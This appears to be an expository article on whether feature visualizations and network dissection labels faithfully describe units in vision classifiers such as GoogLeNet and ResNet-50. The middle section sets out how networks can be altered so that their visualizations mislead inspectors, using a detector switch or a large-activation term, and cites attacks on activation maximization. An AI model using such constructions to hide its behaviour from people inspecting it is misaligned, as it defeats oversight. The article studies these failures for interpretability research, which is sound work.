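# The reliability of feature visualizations and network dissection labels in vision models

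## Units, feature visualizations and dissection labels

Feature visualization and network dissection are two methods for describing what a single component of an image-recognition network responds to. Feature visualization yields a picture, namely a synthetic image that drives the component's output very high. Network dissection yields a word, such as "dog" or "snow", from a fixed list of concepts that people have marked in photographs. Both aim at a general description, one that holds across images. (A saliency map, another common tool, highlights the pixels that mattered for one image only.)

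Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, have based much work on these descriptions. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that feature visualizations "underpin many of our intuitions about the inner workings of neural networks", and that the field knew relatively little about how reliable the visualizations are.

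### A classifier and its units

The example throughout is GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network. It is old and small by current standards, but much of the work on single units uses it. It takes a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as 150,528 numbers (red, green and blue values for each pixel). It outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some classes are similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

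GoogLeNet has 22 layers with adjustable weights between its input and output. Each layer takes in a block of numbers and computes a new one. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning that a small window of weights, called a filter, slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel.

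The first layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels and moving two pixels at a time, so its output is 64 grids of 112 by 112. Deeper layers have coarser grids and more channels. The layer that researchers call mixed4e outputs 832 channels on a grid of 14 by 14. Near the end, the network averages each of 1,024 channels over its whole grid, and the last layer computes the 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of those averages. Training sets all the weights, and nobody specifies what each filter should detect, so researchers need a method for finding out.

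A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron, such as a class score, in a layer that has no grid. Its activation is the number it outputs, either at one grid position or for a whole image. A channel's activation for a whole image combines the values at all grid positions into one number, often their mean. A unit is therefore a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a number *f(x)*, and a visualization or a label is an attempt to describe that function in a form a person can understand.

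Some units look easy to describe. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined many of GoogLeNet's units by hand. They found families of curve detectors in an early layer, with each detector tuned to a different orientation. In mixed4c they found a car detector whose weights favor wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top.

Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something subtle that cats and cars might share and concluded that there was nothing, because the visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has units by spreading one feature over several units that mainly respond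 to other things. In GoogLeNet, the layer after the car detector spreads "car" over a number of units that mostly respond to dogs, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph. Superposition is a problem for any method that gives each unit one picture or one word.

### Feature visualization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, under the name activation maximization. They posed it as an optimization problem:

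maximize *f(x)* over all images *x* with ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Here ‖*x*‖ is the overall size of the pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without some such limit, a search could often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast. For one unit of GoogLeNet, the basic procedure runs like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Feed it to the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. This is a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that one pixel value rose.
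4. Change every pixel value a little in the direction its gradient indicates.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation has more or less stopped rising, or after a set number of rounds.

Feature visualization uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

Erhan and colleagues ran this on small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 by 12). They started from nine different random images per unit and, to their surprise, mostly ended up with roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found it mostly specific to its own unit. They therefore claimed that the dominant pattern "provides a good characterization of what the unit does". This is limited evidence for larger images, though. When they moved up to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting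 images no longer led to a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because their images were so simple. GoogLeNet's input has more than a hundred times as many pixels as those larger patches.

The bare procedure also fails in another way on a network of GoogLeNet's size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) showed in *Feature Visualization* that it produces an image full of fine-grained noise, to which the unit responds very strongly but in which a person can make out almost nothing. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that fool a network but that people hardly notice. They do not fully understand where the noise comes from, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or pool neighboring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

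So everyone adds something to push the image toward looking natural. The usual way to write the new objective is

maximize *f(x)* − λ*R(x)*

where *R(x)* is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A common choice for *R* is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Television static scores high on it and a smooth gradient scores low. Unfortunately a sharp edge also costs something, so the penalty discourages fur and whiskers along with the noise. And the researcher picks λ. Nothing in the network says what it should be.

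Jitter is a second remedy. Before each optimization step, the program shifts the image by a few random pixels and usually also rotates and rescales it slightly. A noise pattern that excites the unit only when its pixels line up with the network's grid stops working after such a shift, but a picture of an ear still works. The optimization therefore favors patterns that excite the unit in many slightly different positions.

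The third remedy changes the coordinates the search uses. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad variations in light and dark to differences between adjacent pixels, and a Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. In natural images, neighboring pixels have similar values, so the broad waves carry most of the energy. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert adjust the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and they also remove the correlations between the color channels. This changes which of the best images the search reaches first, but not the set of best images, and in practice the search produces images with far less noise.

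The full recipe in "Feature Visualization" takes 2,560 steps. At each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, jitters it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, jitters it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. The paper reports that the activation keeps rising slowly when the search runs exponentially longer. A published feature visualization is therefore the image a search had reached when researchers stopped it, under the penalties and transformations they chose, rather than the image that maximizes the unit's activation.

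Feature visualizations look most like photographs when the search is limited to images that a trained generator can produce. But this makes it harder to tell what the unit responds to. If the result is a realistic dog's face, the unit might respond only to a patch of fur texture, and the generator might have added the rest.

The recipe has changed little since. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise, penalizes large pixel values and total variation, and applies random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) searches in Fourier coordinates with two small penalties. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, a newer variant that holds the strength of every wave constant and changes only the waves' positions.

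What people visualize has changed more. *SALVE* and the 2026 work on patient images both apply the method to the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope these numbers are less polysemantic than the original units.

### Top-activating images

A much simpler way to see what excites a unit is to run the network on every photograph in a dataset and look at the few that activate the unit most. These photographs, called the unit's top-activating images, are natural images that no optimizer has altered.

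Erhan and colleagues gave practical reasons for synthesizing images rather than relying on photographs that strongly activate a unit. With photographs, one has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common, and it is hard to tell by eye which part of a photograph raised the activation.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a stronger argument. Suppose that the nine photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs on grass. The unit might respond to the dogs, the grass or the combination, and we can't tell which from the photographs because dogs and grass appear together in the dataset. But grass should appear in an optimized image only if it raised the activation. Optimization, they wrote, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Three years later, Olah and colleagues said outright that feature visualization demonstrates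 a causal link, because the optimizer adds things to the image only to raise the unit's activation.

A feature visualization seems to show a pattern that raises a unit's activation, leaving aside whatever the regularization penalties and the image generator contributed. But it shows this only for a synthetic image. To conclude that the same pattern is what raises the activation on photographs, we have to assume that the unit works the same way on both kinds of image.

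Photographs also offer more variety than optimization. One can look at images that activate the unit moderately or barely, while the optimizer returns a single extreme. Unit 143 of the layer mixed4a shows how much variety can matter. Its plain visualization has eyes and downward curves, and a viewer would probably say "top of a dog's head". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that favored differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture was the better guess. The top-activating photographs were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

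For reasons like this, the people who did most to popularize the method never proposed relying on it alone. They wrote in their 2017 article, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." *Zoom In* recommends using both synthetic images and photographs. The synthetic images show what causes a unit to activate, and the photographs show whether a second kind of stimulus also excites it. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues offered seven separate lines of evidence, including tests with artificial curves drawn at controlled angles and a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduced the units' behavior.

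*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the two kinds of image. A search through photographs can return only what is in a finite dataset, which may excite the unit weakly, while an optimizer can reach very high activations by producing unnatural images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues compromise by sampling from a reweighted distribution of natural images, in which an image's probability is proportional to *p(x)* exp(β*f(x)*), where *p(x)* is how likely the image is as a natural image and *f(x)* measures how strongly it excites the unit. With β at zero, the samples are ordinary pictures that give no information about the unit, and as β grows they shift toward whatever excites it. The samples come from a diffusion model, the kind of system behind most AI image generators, so the earlier concern about what the generator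 contributes partly remains.

### Network dissection

A person still has to look at a visualization and say what it shows. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to automate that step and score the answer.

The method depends on a dataset called Broden, which merges five existing collections of annotated images. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors. For most concepts the annotation goes down to the pixel, so that a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" all at once. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Broden is the probing dataset here, meaning the set of images on which one records a unit's activations in order to label it. For each unit the procedure is as follows:

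1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation at every grid position.
2. Find the threshold *T* that only 0.5% of all those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the resolution of the annotations, filling in the gaps by bilinear interpolation (a smooth blend of the nearest values).
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged activation reaches *T*. The marked region is the unit's mask for that image.
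5. Compare the masks with the annotated regions of every concept, and compute the intersection over union for each.
6. Keep the concepts that score above 0.04, and label the unit with the highest-scoring one.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A perfect match gives 1, and regions that never touch give 0. If *M(x)* is the unit's mask on image *x*, and *L(x)* is the region that people annotated with the concept, then

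IoU = Σ |*M(x)* ∩ *L(x)*| / Σ |*M(x)* ∪ *L(x)*|

with both sums running over the dataset before the division. (They skip images that have no annotation of the concept's type, so that a color label, say, does not lose points on images without color annotations.) To take invented numbers: suppose that a unit's masks cover 1 million pixels in total, that people marked 2 million pixels as "dog", and that 300,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 2.7 million pixels, the IoU is about 0.11, and "dog" passes.

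The threshold discards nearly all of the unit's behavior. It keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, which on a 14 by 14 grid is about one position per image on average, and treats the rest as "off", whether they were moderate or zero. The label also names only one concept, even when several pass the lenient cut-off of 0.04. Unit 55 of mixed4e could in principle pass it for both "cat" and "car", but its label would include only one of them.

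Bau and colleagues made fairly strong claims for the result. They called IoU an "objective confidence score for interpretability" that is comparable across networks, and they used it to rank architectures and training methods by how many distinct concepts their units matched. Moving the 0.04 cut-off changed the counts but not the ranking. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper by the same group, concluded that deep networks' representations are "more interpretable than previously thought".

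They backed this with two experiments. One tested whether single units deserve labels, since earlier work had reported that random mixtures of units look just as meaningful. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet (an older classifier, here trained to recognize scenes) and replaced them with 256 random mixtures by rotating the space of activations. A rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it, so the rotated network classifies exactly as well as before. Dissection nonetheless found 80% fewer distinct concepts in it. This is good evidence that units line up with human concepts much better than random directions do, though it doesn't show how well they line up in absolute terms.

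The other experiment tested whether people agreed with the labels. Raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of them. Among AlexNet units that people had already found interpretable, the raters accepted 71% of dissection's labels in the fifth convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the phrases written by other people. In one disagreement, dissection labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". The raters saw only the patches with the highest activations, so these percentages don't show whether the labels also fit a unit's weaker activations.

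Bau and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation, that "network dissection works only as well as the underlying data set". A unit that responds cleanly to something Broden lacks will score badly or get the label of an overlapping concept that Broden includes.

Later methods drop the fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a system trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units. MILAN writes a phrase for a new unit from 15 top-activating images with the active regions marked. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no concept annotations. It takes any set of photographs and any list of words, uses CLIP (a model trained to match images with text) to score every word against every photograph, and chooses the word whose scores best track the unit's activations. More recently, according to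 *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers have tended to give the top-activating images to a general-purpose model and ask it for an explanation.

### Three things an explanation can get wrong

Network dissection may label a unit "dog", or the unit's feature visualization may look like a dog. Either result could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

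One test of an explanation is whether it predicts the unit's activations on held-out natural images, which played no part in producing the explanation. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs should be able to say which of two new photographs activates it more. Experiments with human viewers measure this for visualizations, and comparisons with labelled photographs measure it for concept labels.

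To test whether the concept named in a unit's label makes the unit fire, researchers have to show it images of that concept, with and without the usual surroundings, and record its response. Every photograph that strongly activates a unit might contain a dog even though most dogs don't activate it, for example because it responds only to floppy ears. The unit might also be responding to the lawns in those photographs rather than to the dogs.

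A unit could track dogs perfectly and still barely affect the network's output, if the later layers give it almost no weight. Setting its activation to zero, which researchers call ablation, would then leave the network's answers about dogs unchanged. Neither feature visualization nor network dissection measures this effect for a unit in the middle of the network, because the objective *f(x)* − λ*R(x)* and the IoU formula include nothing from the layers after the unit.

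## Networks built to show misleading visualizations

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a unit is guaranteed to work the same way on photographs as on synthetic images. In work first released in 2023, they altered two standard classifiers so that the units' visualizations changed completely, but the classifiers still processed photographs almost exactly as before. Other researchers had already built networks that produce misleading saliency maps, but Geirhos and colleagues say nobody had done the same with feature visualizations.

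These are existence proofs. They establish that such networks are possible, not how common they are.

### How one unit can follow two functions

The image in a visualization search never looks like a photograph at any stage. To test how easily a network could tell the two apart, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier on photographs and on images from many stages of the search. It correctly classified 99.49% of held-out images, even though the held-out visualizations were of units not used in its training. When they turned off the random shifts, rotations and rescalings that the search normally applies, the visualizations looked substantially different, but the classifier was just as accurate.

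A network can therefore contain a detector that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search, and another part of the network can use that number to choose between two units. The paper's example has one unit that responds to donuts and another that responds to feathers. Let *x* be the donut unit's activation, *y* the feather unit's activation and *z* the detector's output, and let *k* be a fixed large number. A new unit then outputs

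*N* = max(0, *x* − *kz*) + max(0, *y* + *kz* − *k*)

If *x* and *y* are not negative and *k* is at least as large as both, then *N* = *x* when *z* = 0, and *N* = *y* when *z* = 1. This lemma follows by substitution. When *z* = 0, the first term of *N* is *x* and the second is max(0, *y* − *k*), which is zero because *y* ≤ *k*. When *z* = 1, the first term is max(0, *x* − *k*), which is zero because *x* ≤ *k*, and the second is *y*.

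Here is how that works out with *k* = 100 and some invented activations:

| Image | *x* (donut) | *y* (feather) | *z* | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 2 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Photograph of a donut | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise at the start of a search | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Finished visualization | 90 | 4 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

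(The size of *k* matters. If it were only 30, the donut photograph would leak 10 through the first term.)

On photographs, the new unit detects feathers and ignores donuts. But *z* stays at 0 throughout the search, so the new unit's output and the gradient that guides the search are the same as the donut unit's. The search therefore produces a picture of a donut, and anyone who looks only at that picture will conclude that the unit detects donuts.

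Donut patterns do raise the new unit's activation on the kind of image that the search visits, so the causal link that Olah and colleagues claimed for optimized images still holds in the altered network. The mistake is to assume that a donut in a photograph would also raise the unit's activation.

A second lemma generalizes this. For any two units whose activations have an upper limit, any search algorithm and any way of choosing the starting image, there is a network that matches one unit on every image the search produces and the other unit on every photograph, provided that the search never produces an image that could also turn up among the photographs. Top-activating images don't meet this condition because they are photographs, so this particular switch can't make them misleading, and the new unit's top-activating images would still show feathers. The condition is also less certain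 to hold for visualizations from a realistic image generator, which a detector would presumably find harder to tell apart from photographs.

### What happened to the altered networks

Geirhos and colleagues first modified GoogLeNet, putting a switch on every unit of its last layer, which holds the class scores. In one version, every class score displayed the visualization that belonged to the class 100 places along in the list. The network's top guess was correct for 68.744% of ImageNet's validation photographs, down from 69.146%, and the correct class was among its top five guesses for 88.330%, down from 88.858%. The top guess was correct for about 200 fewer of the 50,000 photographs because the detector occasionally misclassifies a photograph as synthetic and lets the wrong unit's signal through.

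In another version, the switch led to a filter whose weights were the pixels of a chosen image, so the substitute picture did not have to come from another unit. The resulting visualization was a somewhat distorted Mona Lisa.

The switch leaves the original feather and donut units in the network with their ordinary visualizations, so only the new unit's picture is misleading. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that it's already a problem if a viewer can't trust the picture of a given unit.

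The second network, a ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier than GoogLeNet), relies on the size of activations instead of a detector. The search for a visualization pushes a unit's activation far above anything that photographs produce. The layer therefore keeps its existing computation, with an added term that stays at zero for photographs and becomes large only at extreme activations. As a made-up example, suppose a unit never exceeds 20 on any photograph, but the search drives it to 200. A term that switches on above 20 would not change the layer's output for any photograph, but it could dominate the visualization.

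They did this to a randomly chosen layer in the middle of the network. All 512 of its units then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. The result was the same when the search began from a photograph instead of noise. It also held for an earlier layer and for more than one layer at once.

Two equally accurate networks can still behave differently, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also counted how often each altered network gave the same answer as the original, using photographs from outside the original dataset. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection with the same 1,000 classes, on which standard classifiers do noticeably worse. NINCO is a more drastic test because its photographs show only things outside those classes.

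| Altered network | Same answer on ImageNet-V2 | Same answer on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet with switches | 9,952 of 10,000 | 5,797 of 5,878 |
| ResNet-50 with added term | 10,000 of 10,000 | 5,878 of 5,878 |

The switches do slightly worse on NINCO, at 98.62% agreement, presumably because the detector was not trained on photographs of that sort. These figures measure agreement between the networks' final answers, not between the activations of single units. This distinction hardly matters for GoogLeNet, since the altered units are the class scores that decide the answer. For ResNet-50, the design gives a better reason to believe that the units behave as before, because adding zero to an activation does not change it.

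The last check used a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes to an image. The outputs of such networks tend to change less abruptly as the image changes, but this network's visualizations were only slightly harder to tamper with. Without retraining, the detector from the GoogLeNet experiment still separated photographs from these visualizations with 99.19% accuracy. The researchers took that as sufficient, given the lemma, and did not report building the full switch.

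The added term was harder to apply to the adversarially trained network, where photographs and visualizations produced more similar activations. For some units, certain photographs scored slightly higher than the visualizations, so no threshold could separate the visualizations from every photograph. The researchers chose a threshold that about 1% of photographs exceed, and again got nearly identical visualizations across the layer. This time accuracy fell, from 63.924% to 63.784%. Robustness narrowed the gap in activations that the method exploits, but not enough to stop the method from working.

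### Two failures under one definition

Geirhos and colleagues define an unreliable visualization method twice, once in words and once in symbols, and the two versions don't say the same thing. In words, a method is unreliable if one can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data. In symbols, writing *m(u)* for the visualization of unit *u*, a method is unreliable if

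there are units *u* and *v* with *m(u)* = *m(v)*, although *u* and *v* behave differently

The sentence describes the same behavior with different pictures. The formula describes different behavior with the same picture.

Different visualizations for the same behavior can be harmless. Those of unit 143 in mixed4a, for example, varied but all fitted dog fur. Such differences are a problem only if one of the visualizations would lead a viewer to expect the wrong thing, as a donut does for a unit that responds to feathers.

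If two units behave differently but have the same picture, there is no such harmless reading, at least when the difference is large. A viewer who has only the picture must make the same prediction for both units, and will be wrong about at least one of them. This matters more for interpretability, where people reason from the picture to the behavior and not the other way round. (The impossibility theorems in the same paper develop this idea.)

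The donut switch demonstrates both failures. The new unit behaves like the original feather unit on photographs but has a different picture, and it has the same picture as the donut unit but behaves differently. In the ResNet-50 layer, the change gave each unit a new picture without changing its behavior. It also left the 512 units with nearly identical pictures even though they behave differently, though the formula strictly requires identical ones. The Mona Lisa version mainly shows that a unit can keep its behavior and get a new picture.

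Both versions of the definition depend on what counts as behavior. If behavior included a unit's responses to synthetic images, the new unit and the feather unit would behave differently, and their different pictures would be no surprise. Both versions count only responses to relevant test data, which in the experiments means photographs. That seems to me the right standard for the method, since people want to understand how the network handles photographs.

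### Nobody builds such a network by accident

A natural objection is that these networks were deliberately built to mislead, whereas ordinary training doesn't add a detector for synthetic images and connect it to a donut unit. On this view, they give no reason to trust a normal network's visualizations less.

Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether deliberate deception of this kind will become realistic, and that most developers have good intentions. They built the altered networks mainly as "a proof of concept" that visualizations can be completely independent of a network's behavior on natural images. To examine whether anything similar happens in networks that nobody has tampered with, they use a separate similarity test on an unmodified GoogLeNet.

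The proof of concept shows that a visualization can be uninformative about photographs even though the search follows the unit's own gradient and so finds only what the unit responds to. In the altered networks, this search produced a donut for a feather detector. Trust in the method therefore has to rest on evidence about how trained networks actually behave.

Ordinary networks already have half of what the trick needs. The detector learned to recognize visualizations of an unaltered GoogLeNet, and activations on photographs differed from activations on visualizations in an unaltered ResNet-50. The researchers added a unit that behaves differently on photographs than on visualizations. Training on photographs alone doesn't directly reward or penalize such a unit, because all of the training images are photographs.

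Another reply, from *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024), is that anyone who can run feature visualization already has the network's weights and can inspect its architecture. Extra units would be especially conspicuous in a standard design such as GoogLeNet or ResNet-50. This is a fair criticism of the two constructions as practical deceptions. It is a weaker defense of the visualizations, because the picture alone would not reveal the problem.

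An intact architecture doesn't guarantee reliable visualizations either. Researchers have manipulated what a network shows without adding any parts and with little loss of accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues changed visualizations, and Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) changed top-activating images in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) changed both together in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*.

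A different visualization method might defeat a particular construction. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that stopping the search at a moderate activation, instead of the maximum, could get around the added term in ResNet-50. The donut switch would still work, because its detector responds to what the image looks like, not to how strongly the unit activates. They expect attacks and defenses to keep adapting to each other, as they have with adversarial examples, where any fixed attack or defense is easy to beat.

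## How ordinary networks process visualizations and photographs

In the network with the donut switch, photographs and visualizations reach the same unit by different routes. Training might produce something similar unintentionally. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified GoogLeNet processes photographs and visualizations of the same class, layer by layer.

They visualized the class scores in the last layer because researchers know in advance what these units should detect. For example, training raises the crocodile score on photographs of crocodiles and lowers it on everything else. If a visualization of that score explains how the network recognizes crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as crocodile photographs do.

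### Comparing activations layer by layer

A layer's response to one image is a list of activations, one for each grid position of each channel. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two such lists are. It replaces every activation with its rank within its own list and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if the activations are in the same order in both lists, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

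Geirhos and colleagues picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and made 10 visualizations for each. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified, since the class score doesn't respond properly to those. They then compared activations at 138 layers and sublayers. The largest of these has 802,816 values, and a single comparison there takes about a third of a second. They estimated that comparing all of ImageNet's validation photographs across classes would have taken about 1,800 years. Even with 10 classes, they compared only a sample of the possible pairs.

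The raw correlations are hard to interpret, because any two photographs have something in common. So the researchers rescaled them at each layer:

score = (*v* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*)

Here *v* is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, *s* is the average between two photographs of the same class, and *d* is the average between photographs of different classes. A visualization scores 1 if it resembles the photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. With invented values of *s* = 0.50, *d* = 0.40 and *v* = 0.42, the score is (0.42 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.2.

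The division exaggerates small differences where *s* and *d* are close. If *s* were 0.32 and *d* were 0.30, a visualization at 0.32 would score 1 and one at 0.29 would score −0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where *s* and *d* differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighboring layers.

The score stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rises only in the last third. In the first two thirds, crocodile photographs have about as little in common with a crocodile visualization as with photographs of flowers or pizza. The pattern is the same with Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks, and with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists.

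The late rise is only weak evidence in the visualizations' favor. The last layer computes a class score directly from the channels just before it, so a search that maximizes the score must activate the channels with large weights for that class. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer can come from different activations in earlier layers.

They accept that a visualization's edges and colors may differ from those of photographs. But Olah and colleagues had described units in the middle and later layers that respond to object parts and more complex concepts. They argue that if a visualization explains how the network handles photographs, the network should process the two similarly in those layers. In many of the middle layers, it doesn't.

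### Are visualizations just unusual images?

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check because they are out of distribution, meaning too different from the network's training images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two outside image collections, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. They recomputed both baselines from each collection and rescaled the old visualization results against them. If unfamiliar images generally led to dissimilar activations, the same-class baseline should have dropped sharply, and the visualizations should have looked much better by comparison.

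Except in the last few layers, two same-class photographs from either ImageNet or NINCO were much more alike than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph. The researchers concluded that either distribution shift plays no role, or the shift from ImageNet to visualizations is much larger than the shift from ImageNet to NINCO.

The second possibility is quite plausible, because a small classifier could tell visualizations from photographs almost without error. The control is also imperfect because it compares NINCO photographs with other NINCO photographs. Both images in such a pair are unfamiliar in similar ways, whereas a visualization is the only unfamiliar image in its pair. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with original ImageNet photographs of the same class would have matched the visualization pairs more closely.

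Visualizations and photographs differ in how strongly they activate units, a difference the altered ResNet-50 exploited. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that synthetic images almost always excited units about ten times as much as photographs did. When they stopped optimizing the synthetic images early enough to match the photographs' activations, the images looked no more natural. They had much less color contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

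Even if distribution shift fully explains why the network processes visualizations differently from photographs, the difference still makes it hard to learn from the visualizations how the network processes photographs.

### What different activations say about the unit

A low similarity score means that visualizations and photographs produce different activations on the way to a class score. A visualization may still correctly show what raises the class score.

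Suppose a visualization shows only the scales and teeth that matter to the crocodile score. Crocodile photographs also contain water, mud and sky, which activate many units that the visualization does not. The check counts these differences, although leaving out irrelevant background is supposed to be an advantage of optimized images. A photograph of a duck also contains water and sky, so it gets some similarity that has nothing to do with crocodiles. A visualization could therefore contain the right features and still score 0, if not looking like a photograph lowers its similarity as much as the features raise it.

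The check also doesn't measure which activations matter to later layers. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) uses a similar layer-by-layer comparison to study attribution methods, which rate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. It adds an intervention to test whether the output depends on the activations, because similarity shows only that two sets of activations are close. The GoogLeNet experiment has no intervention, so the "different paths" that Geirhos and colleagues describe are only different activations.

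*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces circuits, the sets of connections that a network uses for a particular class, in a vision transformer (a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which supports the assumption that similar images take similar routes through the network. But repeated runs for a single class produced circuits that were not identical, so there may be no single correct route to compare a visualization against.

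*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives more direct evidence that some visualizations contain the wrong things. It used the Fourier method from "Feature Visualization" to make images that maximize class scores, then had each network classify its own visualizations. ResNet-50 assigned only 21.30% of them to the intended class, and the rest scored even higher for some other class. The figure was 15.53% for DenseNet-121 and 60.07% for ConvNeXt, two other convolutional classifiers. These figures depend on the settings, and ResNet-50's dropped to 3.43% at a higher image resolution. Even so, a visualization that the network assigns to a different class is a poor guide to what the network detects in the intended class.

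The clearest mismatch involves channels in the middle of a network. In an early version of their paper, from 2023, Geirhos and colleagues looked for channels that output zero on every image in ImageNet's training set and found 156 in ResNet-50, or 0.69% of its channels. They visualized five of these silent channels alongside five ordinary ones from the same layer. The silent channels' visualizations also showed patterns, and there were no obvious differences between the two groups.

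Silent channels are rare, though, and GoogLeNet had none, so they can't explain its low similarity scores. They do show that a channel with an ordinary visualization may not respond to photographs at all.

### Other networks and other recipes

Geirhos and colleagues ran the similarity check only on class scores, in one network and with one visualization method, and they noted that other networks might give different results. A unit in the middle of the network is harder to test because nobody knows in advance which photographs should count as its class. Researchers could use its top-activating images, but then the test would depend on another explanation of the unit that might be incomplete.

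Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, repeated the check on GoogLeNet and on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using a method of their own. They optimize pixels directly instead of Fourier waves, penalize large differences between neighboring pixels and apply much stronger random transformations. They call the resulting images prototypes. For 11 randomly chosen classes, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs per class and measured how well various images correlated with that average. These are raw Spearman correlations, averaged over all layers:

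| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of a different class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

By this measure, prototypes are closer to the class average than the photographs are. The standard visualizations again did badly. For ResNet-18, Tagade and Rumbelow report scores of 0.33 for mosquito net, 0.22 for Alaskan malamute and 0.31 for flute, all lower than the 0.41 for photographs of a different class. Prototypes of the same three classes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. So at least part of the failure comes from the method used to generate the standard visualizations, and a different method can avoid that part.

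The prototypes' lead over real photographs is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaging 100 photographs cancels most of what is unique to each one, including its background, so an image with typical features and no particular background can easily be closer to that average than any real photograph. Tagade and Rumbelow also tried 125 combinations of transformations and kept the one with the highest similarity score. They tuned on goldfish, which was not one of the 11 test classes, so the high scores did carry over to new classes. But the method was designed to do well on this check, so its success is not independent evidence that the prototypes are right.

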